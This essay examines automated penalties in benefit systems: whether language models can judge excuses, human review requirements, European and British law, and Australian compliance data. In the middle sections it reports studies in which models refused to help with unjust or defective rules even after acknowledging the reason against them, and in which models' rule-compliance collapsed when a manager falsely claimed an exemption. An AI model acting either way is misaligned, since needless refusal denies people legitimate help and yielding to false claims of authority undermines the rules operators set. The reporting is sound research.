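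Training on the public's answers would also teach a model the public's blind spots. Buckwalter and Turri's participants were far more likely to accept that someone was unable to act because of a car accident than because of depression. A benefit agency that fine-tuned a model on such answers could end up excusing people with broken legs but penalising people with depression. The agency would do better to train the model on the decisions of experienced tribunal judges, though the judges would have to write many more explanations than they do now.

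### What later models do

All 13 models are now more than a year old, and later ones are far better at strict logic. By April 2026, the strongest were following nested exceptions in an insurance policy almost perfectly. Models still had trouble with longer policies and messier facts in *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a test published in June. Ten leading models were given 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with a written policy, and had to name exactly the set of rules the chatbot had broken.

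With about 16 independent rules per policy, GPT-5.5 got the whole set right in 54.0 per cent of cases. When the researchers added exceptions and conditions, its score fell to 35.3 per cent, which was still the highest of any model. The policies also grew to about 29 rules, so exceptions do not explain the whole drop. Exact match is also a strict standard, because the average conversation broke about six rules and one mistake counted as failure.

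The types of mistake are more informative than the scores. Models often judged that the chatbot had broken a rule and did not change that judgement when an exception applied. They also applied exceptions that did not fit, because one phrase seemed to match and they overlooked the rest of the conversation. A model judging missed appointments might similarly see the word "hospital" and excuse a man who had spent the morning visiting a friend there. The first mistake would lead to wrongful penalties and the second to wrongful excuses, so an agency could not fix both by making the model more lenient or more strict.

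An AI model might judge excuses better if it is asked narrower questions. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already picked out, it matched the whole set of correct answers in 51.5 per cent of the cases with exceptions. A missed appointment usually involves one or two duties, which is closer to this easier task. The researchers did not test people, so nobody knows whether a trained official would have done better. The correct answers came from a majority vote of other models, and experts checked only a sample.

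An AI model can also recognise a good reason without acting on it. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule and gave them to 18 versions of recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4. In most of the requests, the rule was unjust, wrongly applied or open to a justified exception. In those cases, the models discussed the reason against the rule 57.5 per cent of the time but refused to help 75.4 per cent of the time. They helped 22.7 per cent of the time when the user had a compelling reason for an exception to a valid rule.

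These models were advising the person bound by the rule, and in that role caution about helping someone break a rule may be reasonable. A model that judges excuses only has to assess whether the reason is good. Still, an agency should check that its model does not write sympathetically about the ambulance and then stop the payment anyway.

Grok 4 was the most helpful model, assisting with 58.0 per cent of the requests about defective rules, but also with 33.5 per cent of the requests to get round good ones. Such leniency would excuse the job seeker in Spain as well as the woman on the ward.

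### Models in the judge's seat

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) had GPT-4o decide an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was remorseful in half the versions and mocked the court in the other half, a difference that was legally irrelevant. The judges leaned towards the sympathetic defendant and gave little weight to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had done.

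In the second, more ordinary case, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, asked GPT-5 which of two states' laws applied to a car accident. Under one, the injured woman would get $750,000 for pain and suffering and similar losses, and under the other no more than $250,000. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, compared with 52 per cent of 61 federal judges. Sympathy for one side made no significant difference to GPT-5's answers or the judges'. The judges seem to have disliked the $250,000 limit. The law required it in 46 per cent of their cases, but only 31 per cent of them applied it.

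Posner and Saran doubt that the model's record makes it a better judge. Judges who depart from the letter of the law may be pursuing justice, and the law may need that to develop and keep public support. Schauer's "pressure-release valve" is a similar idea. According to UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner thinks models are unlikely to replace human judges soon.

This formalism may be less alarming for claimants than it sounds. Sympathy was legally irrelevant in both experiments, and a good judge of excuses should ignore it too, because a rude man who was in hospital has the same excuse as a polite one. But inability is relevant wherever the rule contains an excuse for it. A model that follows the text closely should then give the excuse as much weight as the penalty, which British officials failed to do for the man with epilepsy. Where the rule contains no excuse,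 such a model will probably apply the penalty.

### What developers ask of their models

An agency that builds its system on a commercial model also takes on the developer's guidance on the model's behaviour. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgement where their instructions are silent, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Businesses direct their own applications within boundaries OpenAI sets, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). One of the spec's five core values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

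OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions are worth following. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow the applicable instructions even when some people would dislike the result in a particular case. Otherwise, the company would be settling moral questions for everybody.

If an agency tells the model to accept any reasonable excuse, the model should judge what is reasonable. If the agency says only that penalties are for deliberate failures, it does not seem to have meant them for the woman on the ward. If it says that no excuse counts, the model should probably apply the penalty, unless doing so crosses one of OpenAI's own boundaries.

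It is unclear how well the guidance works in such cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model much about difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, generally favours judgement over fixed rules. The version published in January 2026 nevertheless tells Claude to follow an operator's restrictive instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, as a new employee would. An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. This last protection covers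 a claimant who types her explanation to Claude, because she is a user, but not one whose file Claude only reads.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that a model may give two people with the same excuse different answers, and there is some evidence for this. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models often changed their answers when asked the same legal question again. The least stable did so on up to half of the questions. Those were older models such as GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was perfectly consistent about the car accident, but that case was designed to have a single correct answer, and questions about what is "reasonable" often don't have one. An agency can reduce the problem by running each case ten times and referring it to an official if the answers differ. This would not catch a model that makes the same mistake every time, so the agency would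 also need test cases with known answers.

A model may also favour people who write well. One claimant might write "Was in hosp no phone" while another describes the same situation in three clear paragraphs. Posner and Saran's results offer only limited reassurance, because both sides' arguments in their experiments were in competent legal prose. To reduce this bias, one model could interview the claimant and fill in a form, and a second could judge the form without seeing the claimant's original words. The interviewer could ask follow-up questions, which would help someone who does not realise that the missing phone matters. But the form may leave out an unusual detail that the case depends on. People who cannot hold a conversation with a chatbot, perhaps because of a cognitive impairment, would still need a person.

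Some claimants will invent excuses, and any chatbot can now write a convincing one. A model cannot tell from a message alone whether its author was in hospital. If a record exists, the agency can use it to confirm the excuse, and the model adds little to a data-matched exemption. If no record exists, the agency has to decide whether to believe the claimant. It could accept a first unconfirmed excuse, since one missed appointment does little harm, and ask for more evidence after the third or fourth. It would also have to guard against false claims of permission. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that models' compliance fell sharply when a manager claimed to have authorised an exemption. The system should check a claim such as "my caseworker has already approved this" as it would any other.

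The objection that software has no authority to waive a legislature's rules is the hardest to answer with better engineering. It is weaker where the law contains an excuse, but someone must still have the power to decide whether a case fits that excuse, and a legislature would have to let the agency use a model for that decision. Where the law contains no excuse, the model could at most hold the case and flag the penalty as seemingly unjust to an official with discretion.

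### A test with matched pairs

None of these experiments measured whether a model treats people who could not comply differently from people who could. A better experiment would use pairs of cases that differ only in whether the person could comply. In one pair, a woman goes into hospital on Monday night and misses her appointment on Tuesday. Her phone is at home in one version and beside her bed in the other, and the model would decide whether to penalise her for not calling. In another pair, a man with no car lives 20 miles from the office, and the only bus that morning runs in just one version. Other pairs would cover illness, lack of money, conflicting duties and letters that never came.

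The main result would be the difference between two rates:

D = P(excused | could not comply) − P(excused | could comply)

Here P(excused | could not comply) is the proportion of people unable to comply whom the model excuses, and the other term is the same proportion among those who could. A perfect judge would score 1. A model that excuses 5 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second scores 0.03, and so does a very lenient one that excuses 97 and 94 per cent. A study that measured only refusal rates would show a large difference between these two models, although both barely distinguish the two groups.

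The researchers would test each case under three versions of the rule: one that allows no excuses, one that excuses anybody with a good reason, and one that states only the rule's purpose. Comparing the results would show whether the rigidity that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found came from the models or from the rules they were given. The researchers would also write each case in plain, polished and broken English, to measure any bias towards people who write well, and include records that confirm the story, contradict it or contain nothing about it.

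With 200 pairs, this makes 10,800 versions. Running each ten times would take about two weeks on one machine at 12 seconds a run, and the researchers could repeat the test whenever a developer changed its model. Experienced benefits advisers and tribunal judges would agree the right answers beforehand and leave out any case they could not agree on. Serving officials would judge a sample of the same cases, each seeing only one version from any pair.

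If the best models scored at least as high as the officials under the rule with an excuse, and did not favour polished writing more than the officials did, it would be hard to argue that models are not competent to weigh excuses. If they scored lower, an agency could still use them to collect accounts and search records, but should leave the judgement to someone else. The researchers would have told the models what really happened, whereas a model judging a real claim could not be sure that the claimant's message was true. To test how a model handles that uncertainty, an agency could run it on old cases in which a hospital record turned up only after the penalty, without acting on its decisions, and count how many of those people it would have excused based on their own accounts alone.

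## The case for requiring a human decision before any penalty

Some people would object to automated penalties even if a model did well on tests like these. They would let software pay benefits, send reminders and flag missed appointments, but would allow only an official to stop anyone's money.

The timing matters as much as the human involvement. In Australia the suspension comes before the conversation that could restore her payments, so the woman in hospital loses her income while she waits. Supporters of a human decision would treat the suspension as a penalty and delay it until an official had looked into her absence.

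### Why a person should decide

An official can recognise a good excuse that nobody foresaw. A language model may be able to as well, so this argument counts mainly against fixed-rule software. Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argues that automation can also remove excuses from the policy itself, because agencies start to prefer policies that are easy to code. She cites a legal-services worker in Massachusetts who said that technology staff had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

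Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can provide individual justice, which he describes as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. His argument applies to language models as well. A fraud score instead judges a claimant by what similar people have done. It is less clear that a language model fails her if it reads her own letter and responds to what she wrote. Officials generalise too, and one who has heard thirty stories about broken-down buses may not really listen to the next. Binns's argument is therefore more convincing as a standard for officials to meet than as a description of what they do.

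The person may also be owed a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she argues her case. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. American courts now weigh what the person could lose, how far an extra procedure would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost the government. Citron thinks this test works badly for software, because finding out how a program reached its decision costs too much to justify in any single case, even though a mistake found there may affect thousands of others.

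An agency could instead let software decide and give claimants a person to talk to. Some would find this comforting, but it would not be a hearing, because that person could not change the decision.

Finally, requiring a human decision makes someone answerable for the penalty. An official can explain why she did not believe the story about the ambulance, and her manager can discipline her if she ignored the evidence. Responsibility for software is harder to trace. Colorado's benefits system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. Citron requested the records but could not find out whether programmers or officials had come up with the question.

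Naming an official on each decision does not settle who is responsible for it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, warns that agencies and software vendors can use a human reviewer to shift blame onto junior staff. A manager who gives an official thirty seconds per case should also answer for the mistakes.

### What the law requires in late 2026

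Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's benefit surely has such an effect. But the article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A legislature can therefore let software stop benefits, with human review offered afterwards.

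The word "solely" creates another gap. An agency can escape Article 22 by hiring someone to approve whatever the software recommends, as Popescu Ljungholm (2026) argues in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depended heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a recommended penalty that officials almost always approve could count as an automated decision.

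In February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles actually used to decide about them. National law cannot automatically put trade secrets ahead of this right. A claimant might use the ruling to find out whether the software had looked for a hospital record.

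The European Commission has proposed restructuring Article 22, but an early draft from the member states appeared to drop those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European digital rights network. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and must now negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing wording applies until those negotiations finish.

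Germany restricts automation more directly. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A separate, looser code covers benefits. It allows full automation where nothing about the case calls for an official, and requires the agency to consider relevant facts that the claimant has supplied and the software would have missed. This requirement would help someone who had written to explain her absence, but not the woman on the ward, who has supplied nothing.

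Britain relaxed its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 and lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and provide human intervention on request. The Act treats a decision as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement, so approving the software's output without reviewing it is not enough. It keeps stricter limits for decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, so software that checks hospital admissions before penalising someone could face tighter restrictions than software that does not.

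The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They may not cover the kind of software behind Australia's suspensions, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

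The AI Act could also weaken Article 22. Popescu Ljungholm discusses the legal scholar Claudio Sarra's warning that adding a reviewer to satisfy the AI Act may take a decision outside the GDPR's protection, even if the reviewer does very little. Sarra would ask whether the reviewer judged the case independently of the software, not just whether a reviewer was present.

### Whether reviewers correct software or defer to it

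Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. He then reviewed research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that most of it suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect.

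Reviewers often trust software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. They overlook problems the software has not flagged and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. When London police used live facial recognition, officers judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

People also overrule software when they shouldn't. In several American jurisdictions, judges have often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which has increased detention. Judges have also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

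Later research is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies on AI and judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, while other studies found that judges often overrode such advice. In an earlier laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. These rates do not show whether the reviewers were right. Reviewers should always follow a tool whose advice is always good, and those who follow it 70 per cent of the time might be rejecting the wrong 30 per cent.

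The same review covers a 2025 study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. When researchers gave a model additional information, it predicted these judges' decisions more accurately but the weaker judges' decisions less accurately. This suggests the better judges were making good use of facts the algorithm did not have.

A large field trial offers similar evidence. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child protection workers in an American county who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. About 170 workers took part, in teams of about five. In a randomly chosen share of the 4,681 cases, the team could consult an algorithm that scored the child's risk of entering foster care from 1 to 20. Workers did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

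Children in those cases later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The workers did not simply follow the scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool drew their attention to information it did not contain, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

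This is good evidence against the claim that human oversight never works. But the workers were choosing whom to investigate, with a score as one piece of information. An official who receives a list of penalties ready for approval may find it much easier to approve them. None of these studies tested whether officials can spot the people on such a list who could not have complied.

### What a reviewer needs

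The child protection workers could contribute because they had information the algorithm lacked. An official who sees only "absent, no reply" has no more information about the woman in hospital than the software has. To help her, the official has to find out more by searching hospital admissions, ringing an emergency contact or asking her job search provider when anyone last spoke to her.

An official who spends 15 minutes reviewing each case before a penalty could deal with about 30 cases in a working day. If the agency expects 300 a day, the official will have to approve most of the penalties without reading the cases.

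Reviewers also need authority to refuse the penalty without asking permission or damaging their careers. Software must not take this authority away, as happened in Australia when a system cancelled payments without anyone considering whether to use a legal discretion not to cancel them. But authority alone is not enough. Green points out that American judges already had full power to overrule algorithms and often used it badly.

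Citron would require every system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, including who entered each fact. For the woman on the ward, it might show that the agency sent two text messages to a phone nobody had answered since Monday. Citron would also train hearing officers to expect computer errors and require them to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's findings. She cites research in which both measures reduced automation bias.

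Software could help officials notice patterns in their own decisions. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, suggests systems that prompt officials to consider further factors and show how they and their colleagues have decided similar cases. An official might then notice that they accept car accidents as an excuse in most cases but almost never accept depression.

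Green thinks better working conditions are not enough. He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm should be used in a decision at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. The agency could gather the evidence by slipping old cases into reviewers' queues, including some where a hospital record turned up later, and counting how many wrongful penalties the reviewers stopped. If reviewers stopped only one in ten, the agency would have little basis for calling their review a safeguard.

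The official must also be able to act when someone stays silent, because otherwise people could avoid a penalty by never answering the phone. A reasonable rule might require attempts by phone, letter and emergency contact, a search of records, and a wait long enough to cover an ordinary hospital stay. After that, the official could suspend the payment, but would have to restore it and pay the missed amount if a good reason emerged.

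### Automating only favourable decisions

Supporters of requiring a human decision can still let software act alone when it decides in a person's favor. The software could accept an excuse, renew a benefit or lift a suspension, and would pass a case to an official only when it found no reason to excuse the person. German data protection law already has a similar rule for insurers, which may fully automate a decision that grants a customer's request.

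The main advantage of requiring a human decision is that software cannot by itself penalise someone who was unable to comply. The only mistake it can make alone is to excuse someone who could have complied, which costs the agency money. If officials may withhold a penalty the software has flagged but may not add new ones, the outcome cannot be harsher than if the software had decided alone. This avoids the problem of the judges who overruled recommendations to release people.

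The guarantee holds only if the software stays the same. Green's deeper objection is that human oversight makes people comfortable with bad algorithms. An agency might flag people on weaker grounds because it expects an official to check. If the official then approves nearly every penalty, more people could lose money than if nobody had promised a check.

Suppose again that 1,000 people miss an appointment and 50 of them could not attend. If software finds records that excuse 30 of the 50, officials still have to consider the other 970. At 15 minutes each, their work falls only from 250 hours to about 243. Genuine excuses also fall from 5 per cent of the cases they see to about 2 per cent (20 in 970). Officials who hear mostly bad excuses may stop expecting good ones. They may also assume that the software has checked and rejected each excuse, when it has only failed to find a record. The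 file should therefore state which records the software searched, and should not recommend a penalty.

Offering everyone a second appointment would save much more time. If four in five people attended it and the agency took no further action against them, officials would review only the remaining fifth. Australia's 1.37 million suspensions would then take about 69,000 hours of review a year instead of 343,000, or the work of roughly 40 people instead of more than 200. Some claimants would learn that they could skip the first appointment without losing anything. An agency could limit this by offering each claimant only a few second chances a year.

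### Cost, delay and unfair officials

Even 40 skilled officials cost money that a legislature could spend on benefits. An agency might avoid the expense by offering claimants faster payments if they agree to let software decide everything. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if some calculation predicts they would be better off. The argument is persuasive here because someone who needs money this week is in a poor position to bargain over what happens if she falls ill next year.

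Delaying a penalty does less harm than delaying a claim. Applicants go without money while they wait for an official to approve a new claim, which is a good reason to let software approve claims. If an official has to approve penalties, claimants keep their money during any backlog and the agency bears the cost. This would do little to protect claimants if the agency later demanded the money back, so the law would need to let honest claimants keep what they received while they waited.

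Payment freezes are a harder case. Software may need to hold a suspicious transfer immediately, because a thief could empty the customer's account before an employee reviews it. A strict ban on automated penalties would forbid this. A sensible exception would let the hold last for a few hours and then expire unless a person renewed it. An appeal that takes weeks would not replace this safeguard, because the customer may need the money for rent within days.

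The objection that officials can be biased or harsh is more serious, and the case of the British man with epilepsy supports it. According to 2011 figures from one American Social Security office, some judges approved fewer than 10 per cent of disability claims and others more than 90 per cent. Binns also recognises that individual justice may be unequal if officials apply their judgement unevenly. A claimant who explains herself well to a friendly official may get a real hearing, while another official may only glance at a claimant's file.

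Lobel argues that requiring a human decision can wrong people. Where automation is fairer or more accurate, she would sometimes forbid humans from intervening, and she believes there can be a duty to automate. She compares this with aviation, where people already trust autopilots in bad weather. On this view, a claimant with depression may be better off with software that treats every recorded illness alike than with an official who thinks she should have tried harder.

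Allowing software to grant excuses answers much of this. If the claimant's depression is on record and counts as an excuse under the rule, the software excuses her and no unsympathetic official can reverse that. An official considers her case only if the software would otherwise penalise her. The comparison with aviation is also too favourable, because everyone finds out when a plane crashes, but an agency may never learn that the woman it penalised was in hospital.

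Lobel's complaint about inconsistency still has some merit. Suppose two claimants with undiagnosed depression miss the same kind of appointment, and one official excuses the first while another penalises the second. The second claimant is no worse off than if software had penalised both, but she can fairly object that her income depended on who opened her file. The agency could have a second official review every penalty and compare it with similar cases in which colleagues accepted the excuse. This would reduce the unfairness, but some would remain as long as officials have discretion to show mercy.

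## How many people penalised by benefit systems could not comply

Having an official or a language model consider every penalty costs more than applying one rule to everybody. The extra cost is easier to justify if many penalised people could not have complied. In the invented example of 1,000 missed appointments, the reviewer recognised four in five genuine excuses and wrongly excused one in ten of the people who could have attended. If both kinds of error count equally, this reviewer makes fewer errors than a fixed rule once more than about 11 per cent of the 1,000 could not attend. If a false penalty is ten times as bad as a false excuse, the threshold falls to just over 1 per cent.

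No benefit agency seems to publish the percentage of penalised people who could not comply. Australia comes closest, because its Targeted Compliance Framework includes checks on whether people can meet its requirements, and the government has released some of the results.

### Demerits and zones

Job seekers start in the framework's Green Zone. If they fail to meet a requirement without a valid reason, they get a demerit and move to the Warning Zone. After three demerits in six months, the provider holds a capability interview to check whether the tasks in the Job Plan suit the person. If the provider decides the tasks are suitable and the person reaches five demerits, the person must phone Services Australia for a capability assessment, which takes about half an hour. Anyone who misses a job interview or ignores a job referral goes straight to the next of these checks.

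If Services Australia finds a claimant "not capable" of meeting her requirements, it clears her demerits and she returns to the Green Zone. If it finds her capable, she enters the Penalty Zone and stays there until she has met every requirement for three months. In that zone her payment stops as soon as she is reported for a failure, without the usual five business days to respond. An official then investigates whether she had a reasonable excuse. If she had none, the first failure costs her a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels her payment, and she must wait four weeks and apply again.

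Of the 734,220 job seekers whose payments providers suspended in 2023–24, only 6,895 received one of these financial penalties, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The framework arguably filters out most people before they lose money for good, but even a temporary suspension hurts people who have little to fall back on. The Ombudsman cites research that puts the poverty line for a single adult at $978 a fortnight, more than nearly all single job seekers receive.

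### Half of those assessed were "not capable"

Between July and September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 job seekers who had providers and found 51 per cent of them not capable of meeting their requirements. In about 60 per cent of those cases, the main reason was information the person had newly disclosed. This group cannot be treated as representative of everyone who is penalised. If half of all penalised people could not comply, fixed rules would be very hard to defend.

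They had collected five demerits or missed something that counts as serious under the framework. At that rate, Services Australia would assess about 15,000 people a year, or 2 per cent of the number whose payments providers suspend. Someone who fails five times is probably more likely to have a lasting illness than someone who fails once. But a provider had already interviewed everyone in the group and found them capable, which should have removed the people who most obviously could not comply. Providers found 44 per cent of people not capable at those interviews in 2018–19, according to the *Targeted Compliance Framework Public Data Report* from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework. So it is unclear whether the 51 per cent is too high or too low for job seekers in general.

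"Not capable" also covers more than people who cannot comply. Under Services Australia's *Capability Assessments*, the instructions for its staff, it includes people who cannot meet at least one compulsory requirement, anyone whose Job Plan contains an error, and anyone whom the assessor moves to a different level of service or refers for a fuller assessment. Some errors make compliance impossible, such as scheduling two compulsory activities at the same time. Others impose improper requirements that the person could still meet, such as making a 17-year-old join a work-for-benefits programme.

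DEWR records four reasons for a finding of "not capable": newly disclosed information, ongoing circumstances, a change in eligibility and an error in the requirements. The Ombudsman gives a percentage only for newly disclosed information. People found not capable for that reason make up about 31 per cent of those assessed, and people with ongoing circumstances would add to that figure.

The assessment also misses many people who could not comply. Officials must record whether a person's difficulties are ongoing or only "point in time or short term". If they choose the short-term option, the software skips the section on personal circumstances, so nothing the person has said there can affect the outcome. A woman who missed an appointment because she was in hospital, but has since recovered, would therefore count as capable.

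People who cannot prove their difficulties may also count as capable. Services Australia tells its staff to look for evidence already on file, and they can hold the assessment for two days or longer while the person finds some. If the person cannot supply any, staff must tell them that the difficulty will not count as directly or significantly affecting their capacity to comply. People who never call are not counted in the figures. The provider tells people about the assessment verbally, Services Australia sends no text message, and the payment stays suspended until the person calls.

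In 2018–19 Services Australia's predecessor found that only 19 per cent of the people it assessed were not capable of meeting their Job Plans. DEWR concluded that "only those who are deliberately not meeting their requirements" risked a financial penalty. That does not follow, because a healthy man who is capable of meeting his Job Plan may still be unable to get to an appointment if his train breaks down. In Hart's terms, the agency assessed people's capacity to comply but learned little about whether they had a fair opportunity to use it.

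It is not clear why the figure rose from 19 to 51 per cent. The two figures cover different employment programmes, and the mix of people assessed or the strictness of the assessors may have changed. Such a large change in six years shows that the figure depends heavily on who is assessed and how.

### Who set the requirements

The 51 per cent is not evidence that software misjudged anyone, because providers had negotiated the Job Plans and the software counted the failures and suspended the payments. If a provider requires a man with a bad back to stack shelves, software that works correctly will still penalise him when he can't. The simplest way to reduce the number of people who cannot comply may be to set requirements they can meet.

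Providers often did not follow the correct procedure for updating a job seeker's requirements, even after finding that the person was not capable of meeting them. In early 2024 DEWR checked a number of capability interviews and found this failure in 54 per cent of them.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff also observed Services Australia's interviews with job seekers. Providers gave minimal, generic background information. The result depended most on whether people could argue their own case and were willing to describe their troubles to an official they had never dealt with. So some "newly disclosed" information may have been new only to Services Australia, because the job seeker had already told a provider who did not write it down. It also follows that some of the 49 per cent whom officials found capable were simply worse at explaining themselves.

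A draft of the Ombudsman's report described these findings as "overturning" providers' decisions. Services Australia objected that an assessment considers whether the current requirements suit the person, and does not review each earlier demerit. The objection is fair, and it is another reason not to read the 51 per cent as a rate of wrongful penalties.

### Excuses accepted in the Penalty Zone

The investigations in the Penalty Zone are a better guide, because each one concerns a particular failure on a particular day. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported there. It rejected 27 per cent of them, about 4,900, after speaking to the job seeker. The Ombudsman gives the reasons for rejections from July 2022 onwards, which correspond roughly to these kinds of inability:

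| Why Services Australia rejected the reported failure | Share of rejections | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Medical condition | 21% | Incapacity |
| Confusion about the requirement, such as the wrong date or place | 21% | Not knowing what was required |
| Major personal crisis | 10% | Incapacity or a conflicting duty |
| Caring for a relative, bereavement or childcare | 9% | Mostly a conflicting duty |
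| Other reasons | 9% | Unclear |
| Failure wrongly reported, or unforeseeable transport trouble | 8% | Provider's error or physical impossibility |
| No failure, for example because the person attended or got no proper notice | 7% | Mostly no breach |
| Working, at a job interview or doing another activity | 6% | A conflicting duty |
| Homelessness | 5% | Lack of means |
| Language, literacy, culture, a long journey, drugs or alcohol | 4% | Mixed |

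Illness, crisis, caring and homelessness together make up 45 per cent of the rejections. Officials rejected 27 per cent of the reported failures, so these four reasons account for about 12 per cent of all the failures they investigated, or about 18 per cent with the people who were confused. Both figures are above the 11 per cent at which the reviewer in the invented example starts to make fewer errors than a fixed rule.

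That comparison is rough. Services Australia excuses people who could have complied only with great difficulty, so counting only those who could not comply at all would give a lower number. Officials accepted some medical excuses without evidence, and a few of those may have been false, but officials may also have disbelieved people who were telling the truth. These job seekers were a small group with long records of missed requirements, and two sets of interviewers had already found them capable. Still, the number of genuine excuses officials found in this group is evidence against the view that such excuses are too rare to matter.

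Payments to all of these people had stopped as soon as the failure was reported. Such a suspension generally lasts until the person meets a reconnection requirement or the provider records a valid reason. The Ombudsman recommended a review of automatic suspensions in the Penalty Zone, ideally to give people there the same five days as everyone else. Services Australia did not accept the recommendation, saying that the policy was for DEWR to decide.

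DEWR also found errors at an earlier stage. When its staff checked providers' reports of failures from July 2022 to July 2024, they removed between 17 and 19 per cent, depending on how close the job seeker was to the Penalty Zone. The Ombudsman does not break down the removals by reason, so they could be due to paperwork mistakes as easily as illness.

### The discretion that the software ignored

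Until April 2022, the law required Services Australia to reduce or cancel a person's payment if they were in the Penalty Zone and an official decided they had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate even when the person had no reasonable excuse. For example, they could spare someone who had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

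Nobody changed the software, so when an official recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse for a third failure, the program still cancelled the payment immediately. The officials did not consider the new question either. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR's policy staff had assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment would do. DEWR said the amendment was supposed to reflect existing practice, so nobody had planned any changes.

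DEWR's secretary stopped these cancellations on 4 July 2024. By then there had been 985, all unlawful, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but about 16 per cent of the people using the service. Of those affected, 24 per cent had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or a cognitive impairment.

The system had other faults. DEWR's IT staff had found an error in 2020 that kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte finished a review of the whole system and could not give any assurance that its decisions were sound.

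An official had considered and rejected an excuse in each of the 964 cases, so the figure is not a count of people who could not comply. DEWR later reviewed their files to assess whether each person would have kept the payment if somebody had used the discretion lawfully. For 603 of them, or 63 per cent, the information already in DEWR's computers was enough to recommend compensation. The facts that could have saved their payments had been on file, but the program gave nobody an occasion to consider them. This case therefore belongs with those in which the law allows for a person's circumstances but the decision is made without considering them.

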